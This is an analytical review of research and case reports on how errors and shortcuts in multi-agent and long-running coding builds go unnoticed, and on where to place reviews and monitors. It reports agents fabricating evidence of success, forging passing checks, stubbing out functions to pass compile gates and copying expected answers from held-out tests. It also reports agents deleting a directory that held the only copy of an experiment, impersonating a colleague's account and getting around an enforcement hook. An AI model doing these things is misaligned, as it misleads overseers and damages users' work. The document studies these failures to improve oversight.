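- Symptom: the step at which the wrong output became final or the run ended.
- Evidence: whether anything before the symptom contradicted the error, and whether an agent used it, acknowledged it without acting, or never mentioned it.
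- Response: who flagged a problem, what happened next, and whether that removed the faulty information.
- Controls: which safeguards could have detected the error and reached the information it affected.

In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. Many of these runs were short, though. Those with a manager had a median of nine steps, so an early error was often in the second step. Across all the runs, the median distance from error to symptom was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126.

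Across the 95 runs, 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, the type of error closest to shortcuts in a software build. For example, an agent might report a check it had never performed, or give a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real file path, and the tool would report success.

No human repeated the annotation, but the Who&When collection includes human labels for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step Claude labeled as the origin matched that step in 40 of the 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. The two labels have different definitions, so they need not match. The evidence and response fields have no human labels to compare with.

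### Evidence that nobody acted on

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the symptom appeared. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before, so agents took no action in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already there when the error first occurred, so an agent could have avoided it.

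The verifier approved the list of gyms despite noting that the distances were "simulated". This may have made the problem harder to find, because a reader who sees "verified" has less reason to check the distances. Similarly, the stage 4 agent in the invoicing service might report "conversion currently uses a fixed rate; all totals verified". A reviewer could find the stub from the full sentence, but not from a summary that kept only "totals verified". Deference to earlier messages may explain some of these cases, but it can't be distinguished from inattention using the records.

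An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of these, the agent that had made the error or its orchestrator flagged the problem. In another 14 runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan. Four responses removed part of the faulty information, and none removed all of it.

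That last result follows largely from the coding rule. The annotator had to choose an error whose consequences reached the final failure, so errors that the agents had fully repaired did not qualify. In most of the 11 cases where Claude placed the origin after the human-labelled step, the agents had corrected the labelled error and a different one had caused the failure. The study therefore describes unsuccessful responses to errors but does not measure how often responses succeed.

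In 55% of the runs with an orchestrator, the model provider's content filter rejected a request, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The agents in those runs had no later chance to act on the evidence.

### Why a new plan or a checkpoint can keep the error

When an agent replanned, it typically changed its next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the problem. The orchestrator in the Who&When runs keeps a progress log and can detect when the team is stuck in a loop. After detecting one, it issued new instructions based on the same false assumption, and the loop returned in a different form.

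Suppose the stage 4 agent in the invoicing project finds that its revenue report does not match the company's bank statements. Its notes list currency conversion as complete, so it looks for the fault elsewhere. It might change the date range, then how it groups invoices, then how it handles refunds. Each attempt is reasonable if the notes are right. To find the stub, the agent has to stop relying on the notes and open the exchange-rate function.

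The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state from a checkpoint, a saved copy from just before the error, would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared information, which restoring one agent would not change.

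A team also has to know which checkpoints are free of the shortcut. In the invoicing project, a checkpoint from the start of stage 4 already contains the stub. Restarting from a checkpoint before stage 2 removes it, but the agent may write the same stub again if it still has no source of exchange rates.

Some actions change things that no checkpoint saves. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. The 95 coded runs provide little evidence about this kind of damage, because in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

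The annotator also assessed which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have done so in 74% of runs, rechecking beliefs against the environment in 43%, and tests in 21%. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards. A judge could dismiss the evidence just as the gym verifier did, so 74% is closer to an upper limit than to an expected catch rate. The recordings come from collections published in 2025, and newer agents may respond to evidence more often.

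### How long errors stay hidden in coding runs

*Failure as a Process* studies coding runs, which are closer to the invoicing example, and its annotation is better. Zhao and colleagues (not the *SpecBench* team) had Claude draft labels for 1,184 failed command-line runs, and two people then reviewed each run and settled the final labels. They agreed closely, though this may be partly because they worked from the same draft.

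The annotators marked up to three points in each run. The first is the decisive error, which determined the failure but may not be the first error. The second is lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovered. The third is the first visible sign of the decisive error, if there was one.

| Point in the run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | 12 |
| First visible sign | 16 |
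| End of the run | 27 |

At the median, the first symptom appeared about nine steps after the decisive error and four steps after lock-in, so a team that waits for symptoms would often start looking after lock-in. The time available for a repair was typically shorter than these medians suggest. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. About 39% of runs had no gap, while 239 runs had a gap of more than ten steps.

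Lock-in is also a judgment made in hindsight. It marks the point where a particular agent stopped making useful corrections, but a person or a better agent might still have rescued the run.

Most agents kept working after lock-in. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps after lock-in. In another 28%, it mainly ran checks that could no longer change the result. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. A long series of repairs may therefore be a reason to question the diagnosis.

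The agent fabricated evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. A faked result can therefore result from an earlier error that the agent could not fix. A reviewer who finds a faked result near the end of a build has reason to check earlier steps for the original error.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could detect trouble during a run. They showed it the beginning of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the agent had already passed lock-in. Given only the task's name, the monitor caught 18.2% of the cases in which the agent had passed lock-in. Given the task's main requirements, it caught 28.8%, and 82% of its warnings were correct. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

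The requirements helped the monitor most when the agent had ignored one of them. Its catch rate rose from 3% to 22% for those errors, but only from 38% to 42% for problems with the environment, such as a blocked resource. A blocked resource produces visible error messages, whereas an agent that skips a requirement may behave normally, so a reader can see the gap only by comparing the work with the original request. If a handoff summary leaves out the request, anyone relying on that summary has no way to find such a shortcut.

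The study covers 89 tasks and seven models, mostly from 2025. The researchers excluded runs that crashed or timed out, so the delays may differ in the longest and most troubled runs.

### What changes when someone locates the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had human annotators look for the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. The tasks were software repairs, command-line work and biological data analysis. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from a solution. The annotators found a mistake in 1,122 runs, and agents still solved the task in 343 of them (31%).

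Recovery depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents that had made a mistake went on to solve 72% of the software repairs but only 19% of the command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the failing tests and error messages that software repair provides. Their explanation is consistent with the finding in *StaminaBench* that detailed feedback greatly lengthened successful runs, but they did not test it by varying the feedback.

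Acknowledging a mistake made almost no difference to whether the agent succeeded. In software repair, the success rate was 76% whether or not the agent acknowledged its mistake. In command-line work, it was 18% for agents that acknowledged their mistake and 16% for those that did not. This seems to contradict the finding in *Failure as a Process* that agents responded to signs of error far more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

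Rahman's team used language models to record whether an agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it had gone wrong, whereas the other study recorded whether an agent responded to a sign of a problem. An agent can acknowledge a problem and then repair the wrong part. Agents may also be more likely both to respond and to succeed on easy tasks, which would link the two even if responding had little effect. The studies are not fully independent, because both took many of their runs from the public dataset CodeTracer. Rahman's team describes its recovery results as "directional" because they come from smaller samples.

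About 84% of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that the annotators had marked correct. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent. Judging from the paper's totals, about half of them contained no step marked as a mistake, so they are silent by definition, since their last step could not have been marked as one. A reviewer looking for the single step that went wrong in those runs may not find one.

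Six large models acting as outside reviewers also had trouble finding the first wrong step when given complete runs. The best model found it in 27% of the flawed software runs and 32% of the flawed command-line runs, compared with 63% of the much shorter biology runs. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of the software runs and came within three steps in 49%, which might be close enough for a human reviewer to know where to start reading.

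Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but the models made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed software runs, but 39% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the flawed runs. A gate that relies on one model could overload its human reviewers or miss most flawed runs, depending on the model.

The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, on the human labels and used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repair tasks, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, although Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8% in a single attempt.

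Scout made these choices by estimating whether each whole run was correct, so the gains did not depend on telling anyone where a mistake was. No experiment showed an agent its first mistake and then let it continue. Choosing among finished runs also requires several complete attempts, which uses a lot of compute when a build takes hours. Studies have not yet tested whether locating a shortcut halfway through a build would help an agent remove it.

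### Repairs that passed their tests and left vulnerabilities

Researchers can also look for hidden shortcuts in work that appears to have succeeded. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems 150 Python tasks that required writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and relatively small model. They kept the patches that passed the available functional checks, then used a security scanner and a scoring formula to search those patches for exploitable code. This flagged 252 of the 1,030 valid runs, and a manual review confirmed 170 of them.

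In 82 of the confirmed cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, and in 36 it added one that was too weak. Both kinds fit the definition of a shortcut because the agent presented the security problem as solved. In the other 52 cases, the agent introduced a new vulnerability.

In one task, an agent had to repair code that ran system commands built from user input, a flaw that could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

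Of the 170 cases, 115 came from systems that divide the work among roles such as planner, architect, engineer and reviewer. Bai and colleagues traced each of these flaws to the earliest role whose output showed it.

| Stage to which the researchers traced the flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Planning | 31 |
| Design | 56 |
| Implementation | 26 |
| Patterns involving quality assurance | 2 |

Three quarters of the flaws were therefore visible in a plan or design before an engineer agent implemented it. In one case, a planner divided a file-reading task into steps but left out the requirement that users be kept from accessing files outside a certain folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the program did everything in it. That check could not reveal the missing requirement, because the plan lacked it too.

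The coding method tends to attribute flaws to early stages. An engineer can add a protection that the plan does not mention, so some of the flaws that the researchers traced to planning were also failures of implementation. The reviewers rarely flagged the confirmed flaws, but the sample contains only flaws that survived to the final patch, so it leaves out any that a reviewer caught and the engineer fixed. The reviewers also ran on the same model as the planners and engineers, so they may have overlooked the same things.

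The 170 cases are 17% of the valid runs, but this is not a general rate of hidden flaws, because the researchers chose some tasks to find more examples of uncommon patterns and their scanner missed an unknown number of vulnerabilities.

### Shortcuts missing from samples of failed runs

A collection of failed runs contains only errors that led to a recognised failure. A run probably succeeded if the agent repaired its shortcut, and it may also count as a success if nobody detected the shortcut. The collection leaves out both kinds of run, and each omission distorts the results differently.

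Suppose 100 teams build the invoicing service and every build contains the exchange-rate stub.

| What happened to the stub | Builds | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence appeared and an agent repaired the stub | 30 | Success |
| Evidence appeared, nobody acted, and the final test failed | 20 | Failure |
| No evidence appeared until the final test failed | 10 | Failure |
| No evidence appeared and the final test passed | 40 | Success |

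In an invented example, 100 builds contain a stub and 30 of them fail. A researcher who studies only the failures finds evidence of the stub before the final test in 20 of them (67%) and sees no successful repairs. Across all 100 builds, such evidence appears in 50%, and agents repair the stub in 30 of those 50 builds (60%). Studying only failures therefore makes shortcuts look easier to see than they are and agents look worse at repairing them. The same distortions could affect the 72% and 88% in the study by Wang and colleagues.

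The median delay in *Failure as a Process* similarly leaves out shortcuts that never surface, because it covers only failed runs that produced a visible sign. Bai and colleagues make the same point about methods that trace a failure back to the step that caused it, since these methods need a visible failure to start from.

Rahman and colleagues found direct evidence of such cases because they also examined runs that the benchmarks had scored as solved. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, an agent made up a result it should have computed. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged the records. They also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often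 in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to expose them. They do not report how many successes were faked in these ways.

Of 65 unsafe actions that the audit identified across all the runs, 54% were on steps that human annotators had read closely and marked correct. The annotators had judged whether each step led toward a solution, and an unsafe action, such as deleting someone's data, can lead toward one.

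Researchers would need to examine a random sample of runs that passed to estimate how often later work silently inherits shortcuts. Bai and colleagues came closest to this design, but they studied security flaws in short Python tasks rather than stubs in builds that last hours.

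## Case reports from long software builds

Engineers have published detailed accounts of agent builds that ran for hours or days. These accounts can show how a shortcut got past a check and what later exposed it, but not how often this happens, because engineers choose which projects to write about and which problems to mention. They also tend to describe their own products. Of the four cases below, two come from Anthropic staff using Anthropic's models, one from a software project that Anthropic owns, and one from the author of the tool he evaluates. Only one of the four, the C compiler, has also had an outside test.

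### Claude's C Compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project he ran as a researcher at Anthropic in early 2026. He asked 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that needed no outside software, was compatible with the established compiler GCC and could compile the Linux kernel. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

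Agents chose their own tasks, without a planner to divide the work. Each agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder and merged its code when it was done. A new agent then started with no memory of earlier sessions, so it depended on the code, the progress notes and the tests. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests because he expected agents to solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect.

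The agents began with existing compiler test suites, including the GCC torture suite of more than 900 C programs. Once they passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source project, such as the database SQLite. Then they all moved on to the Linux kernel. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that stopped new commits from breaking existing code.

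Zhao and colleagues later tested the compiler on the C compiler task in *SpecBench*, which played no part in the compiler's development. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This 14.5-point gap is small compared with the median gap of 55 points for agents that attempted the task within the benchmark.

The held-out score corresponds to about 50 failures in 299 tests. Half of the tests came from the torture suite, which the agents had already used, and another 88 combined several features in one program. The compiler handled more than 97% of the valid combined programs correctly. Most of the failures were among the 61 tests that use invalid programs, and based on these figures, the compiler must have failed more than 40 of them. Without the torture suite, its held-out score would be about two thirds.

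In one of the failed tests, a function called "add" takes two numbers, but the program calls it with three. GCC reports an error and stops, but Claude's compiler accepted the program and reported nothing. It also accepted programs that defined the same variable twice or stored text in a variable meant for a number.

Compiling more valid programs would never have exposed the missing check. To catch the faulty call to "add", a compiler has to compare the number of values in the call with the number the function takes. In a valid program the two always match, so a compiler with this check gives the same output as one without it. In the four-condition formula, the probability of infection is therefore zero for every valid program tested.

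Compiling the Linux kernel could not expose the problem either, even though the kernel is far larger than any test program, because its source code is valid C. A few short invalid programs would have been enough to expose it. The agents could have checked the results against GCC, which was available to them and rejects such programs.

The agents had finished the compiler and used it to build several large programs by the time Zhao and colleagues ran their test. A developer could probably add many of the missing checks without redesigning the rest, but Carlini found that late changes to this compiler often broke something else.

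The two accounts differ on some facts. Zhao and colleagues write that Claude built the compiler under continuous human supervision, and that it has 186,000 lines and passes the whole torture suite. Carlini reports about 100,000 lines, a 99% pass rate on most suites, including the torture suite, and no active human intervention. He also planned to let the agents keep working after publication, so the benchmark may have used a later version, but that would not explain the difference over supervision. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even careful human guidance leaves such gaps. On Carlini's account, however, people contributed mainly by designing the tests, and the gap was in what those tests covered.

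### What compiling the Linux kernel exposed

Compiling the kernel revealed faults that the smaller tests had missed, but not where they were. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler a random selection of the rest. If the kernel worked, the files compiled by Claude's compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the agents sent some of those files back to GCC until they had narrowed down the cause.

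After that, some pairs of files still failed when Claude's compiler produced both, even though each file worked when the other came from GCC. Checking each file against a reliable reference would have missed these faults. This is good evidence that a full integration test is valuable, but it also shows why finding the cause of a failure at the final check can take extra work.

The same test could not detect a different gap. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this step has to fit within 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so the agents had it call GCC for this step instead. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here". A kernel built this way starts normally, so a reviewer who only watched Linux start would have had no reason to suspect that another compiler made part of it. Building it on a machine without GCC would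 fail at once. Carlini knew about the substitution and disclosed it, so nobody inherited it unknowingly.

### Anthropic's harnesses for web applications

The compiler agents worked towards existing tests, but for a new application somebody first has to decide what to test. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness that the company tried out by building a copy of its chat site, claude.ai. An "initializer" agent listed more than 200 features, with steps for checking each one, and marked them all as failing. Coding agents then worked through the list over many sessions, leaving a progress log and a history of saved changes for later sessions to use.

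The list was meant to address two problems in earlier attempts. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, leaving half-finished, undocumented code. The next agent had to guess what had happened and spend a long time getting the basic application to work again. This problem surfaced quickly because the application was visibly broken. The second problem was harder for agents working on the project to notice. Late in a build, an agent would see how much already worked and declare the job finished.

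A list of failing features makes that mistake less likely because it records the missing work. But the list depends on accurate entries, and ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of the same work, reports that agents tended to mark features complete without testing them from end to end. They did run some checks, such as unit tests or requests sent directly to the server with the command-line tool curl, but a request like that can succeed even if the button that should send it does nothing. Once the feature is marked as passing, the next agent has little reason to check it again.

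Before adding anything, the agent in each session tested the running application by starting a chat, sending a message and checking for a reply. ZenML explains that this kept existing faults from getting worse as new features were added. But the test covered only the central function, so if an earlier agent had wrongly marked the search box as finished, the chat would still work and the session would continue.

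Anthropic added the separate evaluator to its 2026 harness because applications from the earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had bugs that appeared when someone tried to use them. To keep errors out of the earliest stage, the company also told the planner to describe the product without detailed technical instructions, because a wrong detail in the plan could spread to everything built from it.

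At first, the evaluator tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. The post's author spent several rounds comparing its judgments with his own and rewriting its instructions, but bugs remained in deeply nested features that it had not tested properly. A check after every sprint therefore did not guarantee that the next sprint started from sound work.

### Moving the evaluator to the end

Anthropic moved the evaluator to the end of the build because Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had been close to its limits on these applications, and the evaluator had caught significant problems throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably by itself, and the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" for that part. It still helped with features at the edge of the model's ability. Anthropic advises using an evaluator when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably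 alone.

The music-recording program, which cost about $124 to build, is the company's example of the new arrangement. The generator worked for more than two hours before the evaluator gave its first report, so the whole application was in place by then. The evaluator praised the design but found that several central features were only for display. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the sound effects had no visual editors, although the specification required all of these.

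The generator then made repairs, and a second report listed the remaining gaps. Users could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge, and audio recording was "still" a stub. The word "still" suggests that the stub had survived a round of repairs.

The generator could apparently fix many of these gaps without rebuilding the program, so a final check worked reasonably well here. But Anthropic does not describe a comparable build of the same program with a check after each sprint, so this example can't show whether earlier checks would have found more gaps or saved work.

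The evaluator also couldn't hear, which the post mentions as a limit on its feedback about musical taste. This would also make some shortcuts harder to catch. An evaluator that relied on the screen could easily approve an effect that had working sliders but left the sound unchanged.

### The Bun port

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Sumner, describes using agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. For much of the port, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs Sumner.

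A port has an advantage over a new application because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's existing test suite, with about a million assertions, was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. The agents had not written these tests to fit their own code.

However, the tests could not run until very late. Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide for translating common patterns, then tried it on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files without compiling any of them. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, so the author's reasoning could not influence them.

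These reviews found serious faults in code that looked plausible and compiled without errors. In one case, the program passed a block of memory to a library for later use, then immediately freed it. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Tests can miss a fault like this depending on timing, so it helps if a reviewer catches it first.

At the next stage, agents had to make the translated code compile. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and 64 agents worked on them in parallel. Some took the goal too literally and replaced the functions that caused errors with stubs instead of repairing them.

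A stub can compile because the compiler checks that a function accepts and returns the right kinds of value, but not whether it does its job. A function that should read a file and return its length will compile even if it always returns zero. At this point, the agents could pass the "does it compile?" gate by writing shortcuts like this, and they were doing so before any test of Bun's behaviour had run on the new code.

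Two reviewers were already checking these changes, so they apparently let at least some of the stubs through. Sumner also noticed that agents were adding suspiciously long comments to defend their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. According to Sumner, both problems stopped within a few hours. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and reading their output, which is probably how he noticed the stubs.

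The new rule relied on comments that happened to accompany the shortcuts. It would miss a stub without a comment, and other agents might leave no explanation. The timing was also favourable, because all the files existed in draft but nothing had yet run, so no later agent had spent time adjusting working features around a stub.

The test suite would probably have caught many of the stubs anyway, since it checked the behaviour of a mature program in great detail. In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. That number fell to 23 in two days, and by 14 May 2026 the tests passed on all six platforms that Bun supports. But with 972 failing files, agents would have had to separate the effects of stubs from those of ordinary translation mistakes. A stub in a function that no assertion checked could also have remained undetected.

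Willison (2026) searched the published version of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, so the ported version was already running on users' machines. This is evidence that the port works well enough for everyday use in that product, but not that every function is complete.

### Rebuild Dossier and faulty reference checks

Bun's agents had a trustworthy reference, but *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) reports what happened when the reference was wrong. Fawcett's tool helps agents rebuild an existing web application. It records the original's exact inputs and outputs before an agent writes any code. The agent is then supposed to build the new version one test at a time, while small scripts called hooks block actions that break the rules.

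In two applications, with models of different strength, the tests included a side effect of how someone had measured the original program. The agents followed the tests and built that side effect into the new program as if it were a requirement.

Suppose the script that records the invoicing service's output saves only the first 20 characters of each customer's name. The tests made from that recording expect "Northern Shipping an" where the original program printed "Northern Shipping and Storage". An agent that prints the full name fails the test, so it cuts the name short. Later stages inherit the mistake, and a final gate that runs the same tests reports a perfect match. Somebody has to compare the new program with the original, or with what customers need, to see the error.

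This differs from a stub because the agent did what the test required. More testing against the same recording would only further entrench the wrong behaviour. Fawcett declines to infer a rate from the two cases.

Some behaviour isn't captured in the reference that tests compare against. Fawcett's tests compared page text and single screenshots, which can't record movement, so an agent could leave out every animation and still pass. Similarly, the C compiler could pass the torture suite without rejecting invalid programs, because the suite didn't check for that.

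When an agent ran a held-out test and failed, the error message could contain the expected answer, which the agent could then copy into its code. Fawcett changed the material so that agents had less need to look at the held-out tests, but they still ran them two to five times each. A team that uses such tests at its final gate has to prevent the agent from running them, or at least from reading the results.

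In one comparison, an agent that followed the rule of working on one test at a time failed the held-out test, while another that wrote much of the program at once passed every test. Fawcett takes this as a warning that an agent can get a higher pass rate by breaking the rules. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance.

The paper claimed that its hooks "mechanically enforced" a rule against working on parts of the application that had no tests. But in corrections added in October 2026, Fawcett reports that the hook he had released to users crashed every time it ran. The system treated the crash as a minor error and let the agent continue, so a broken hook looked the same as one that had found nothing to block.

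His experiments had not revealed this because they used a separate hook, built for the evaluation. That hook blocked some actions, which the paper reported as evidence that enforcement worked. Like a mock, the hook was a working substitute for the component that users received. It monitored the agent's normal editing tools, but an agent could get around it by writing to a file from the command line.

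A simple test would have been to install the released version and see whether the hook stopped a forbidden change. Fawcett repaired the hook on 22 September 2026, two days after posting a version of the paper that still described it as working.

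## Experiments and cost models on where to place review

Case reports describe the gates a team happened to use, so they can't show how the same project would have gone with earlier or later review. A few experiments come closer by moving a check or measuring how much damage an error does at each step, and cost models use catch rates and repair times to decide where to place review. One experimental study recommends checking the first handoff and another the last step. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from where the researchers planted the errors and what they allowed each check to do.

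### Planted errors in a chain of four agents

For *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each agent received only the text from the agent before it, so the reviewer could not check the report against the filings.

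The reports answered 140 questions about real filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher agent's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then searched the output of every stage with GPT-4o, which acted as a judge without access to the right answers, and with a simple program that compared each number with reference answers and the original figures.

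| Output searched | GPT-4o judge | Reference checker | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came at the first handoff. In the paper's example, a company's cost of goods is $63.1 billion and the planted figure is $71.2 billion. Anyone with the filing can spot that error in a list of extracted figures. Once the analyst has used it to calculate a growth rate, a checker has to redo the calculation, and the writer may plausibly attribute the growth to supply problems.

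Some of the decline may have happened simply because errors dropped out of the text. In a later experiment, the researchers ran the same kind of chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tracked whether each planted error was still present. Without any checks, the share of errors still present fell from 96.8% after the first stage to 60.7% in the final report, perhaps because the writer left some figures out. If the first chain lost errors at a similar rate, the judge had fewer to find at the end. The table does not separate errors the judge missed from errors that were gone.

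The choice of judge mattered more than the stage. When five models searched the researcher agent's output, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. That 36-point gap is larger than GPT-4o's 21-point drop from the first stage to the last. However, these detection rates come without false-alarm rates, so a judge could score higher just by flagging more numbers, including correct ones.

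### An end check that could not repair anything

The later experiment compared three arrangements: no checks, one check after the last agent, and a check at each of the three handoffs. All the checks used the same number-matching program, which had the correct values.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
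| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

*The Hallucination Snowball* concludes that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. The design partly builds in this result, because it mostly compares checks that lead to repairs with a check that does not. The handoff checks marked wrong numbers and passed corrections to the next agent. The end check ran after the last agent had finished, when the report could no longer change. The first two columns therefore describe the same procedure run twice, and the 2.3-point difference between them is probably chance.

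The quality scores have the same problem. The handoff checks appear to lower the score by 0.51 points, but the two arrangements without repairs, which should score the same, differ by 0.28 points. The score also measures only internal consistency, so a fluent report based on a wrong figure can score well.

The paper's other argument against late checks is that the third gate caught only 10.7% of the errors. That figure is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those the first two gates had already helped to remove. Readers can use the published shares to calculate how many errors were left at each gate.

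| Gate | Errors still in the text | Errors caught | Share of all 346 | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 335 | 261 | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 243 | 179 | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the writer | 85 | 37 | 10.7% | 44% |

The last column assumes a gate could catch an error only if the wrong number was still in the text. Even 44% is probably too low for a check working alone, because the third gate received the errors that two earlier gates had failed to remove. In the first experiment, which had no gates, the reference checker still found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text.

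A fairer end check would send the report back for repair. If it found between 44% and 74% of the errors that reached the end, and the agents removed every one it found, between 16% and 34% of the planted errors would survive, compared with 16.2% for the handoff checks. By this rough estimate, the advantage of early checking would shrink from 42 points to between zero and 18.

The recommendation to prioritize checking the first handoff also follows partly from the experiment's design. The researchers planted every error just before that handoff and didn't count new errors that later agents made. In a real project, the analyst and the writer make mistakes too, and a check at the first handoff comes too early to catch them.

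A more robust finding is that repeating the same check added very little. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three gates together caught 76.9%. The paper multiplies the three miss rates to predict that 10.6% of errors should get past every gate, but 23.1% did. That calculation assumes the gates miss errors independently. All three ran the same program, so a number format that it couldn't read at the first gate was probably still unreadable at the third.

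The results apply only partly to software, because code stays in the repository. A reviewer at stage 5 of the invoicing project can still open the exchange-rate function exactly as the agent left it in stage 2. The decline in the table is more relevant to summaries, progress notes and reports, which replace the figures they were based on and may be all that later readers have.

### Planting errors at every step

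In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults throughout the workflow instead of only at the start. They represented each workflow as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose connections pass output to later steps. A planning model generated more than 100 such graphs for reasoning, maths and programming tasks.

The researchers ran each workflow normally, then introduced a fault at one node and ran everything after it again. They used three kinds of fault, in proportions taken from an earlier study of multi-agent failures. In about 53% of cases they replaced the node's output with a faulty one, in 29% they changed its instructions, and in 19% they removed some of the earlier context. They defined a node's vulnerability as follows:

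vulnerability = average loss of final accuracy when the node has a fault

Across more than 15,000 runs, faults at the final node did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults at the first node came second, since a misread instruction there could cause errors in every later step. Faults in between did the least damage because later steps often corrected them. Nodes that combined the output of many others were also more vulnerable, but the number of steps that depended on a node made little difference.

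Ro and colleagues turned this into a rule for a team that can make only a fixed number of checks. The team should check the final node first, then the initial node, then the intermediate nodes in order of how many inputs they combine. With the same number of checks, this rule gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced placement.

The full system also chose a suitable kind of check for each node. It improved accuracy by 18.3% on average over workflows without checks, and its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a method that searched for good workflows by trial and error. The accuracy gain reflects both the placement and the choice of checks. The choice also affects cost, because a single check could cost up to 53 times as much as the step it examined.

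To save time, the system let later steps start while a check was still running and discarded their work if the check changed the result. This reduced the time until the final verified output by up to 48.7%. For instruction-following tasks, it kept the later work if the revised output was similar enough to the original. For code and maths, similarity in wording was no better than chance at showing whether two answers were equivalent, so the system redid everything that depended on any revised step.

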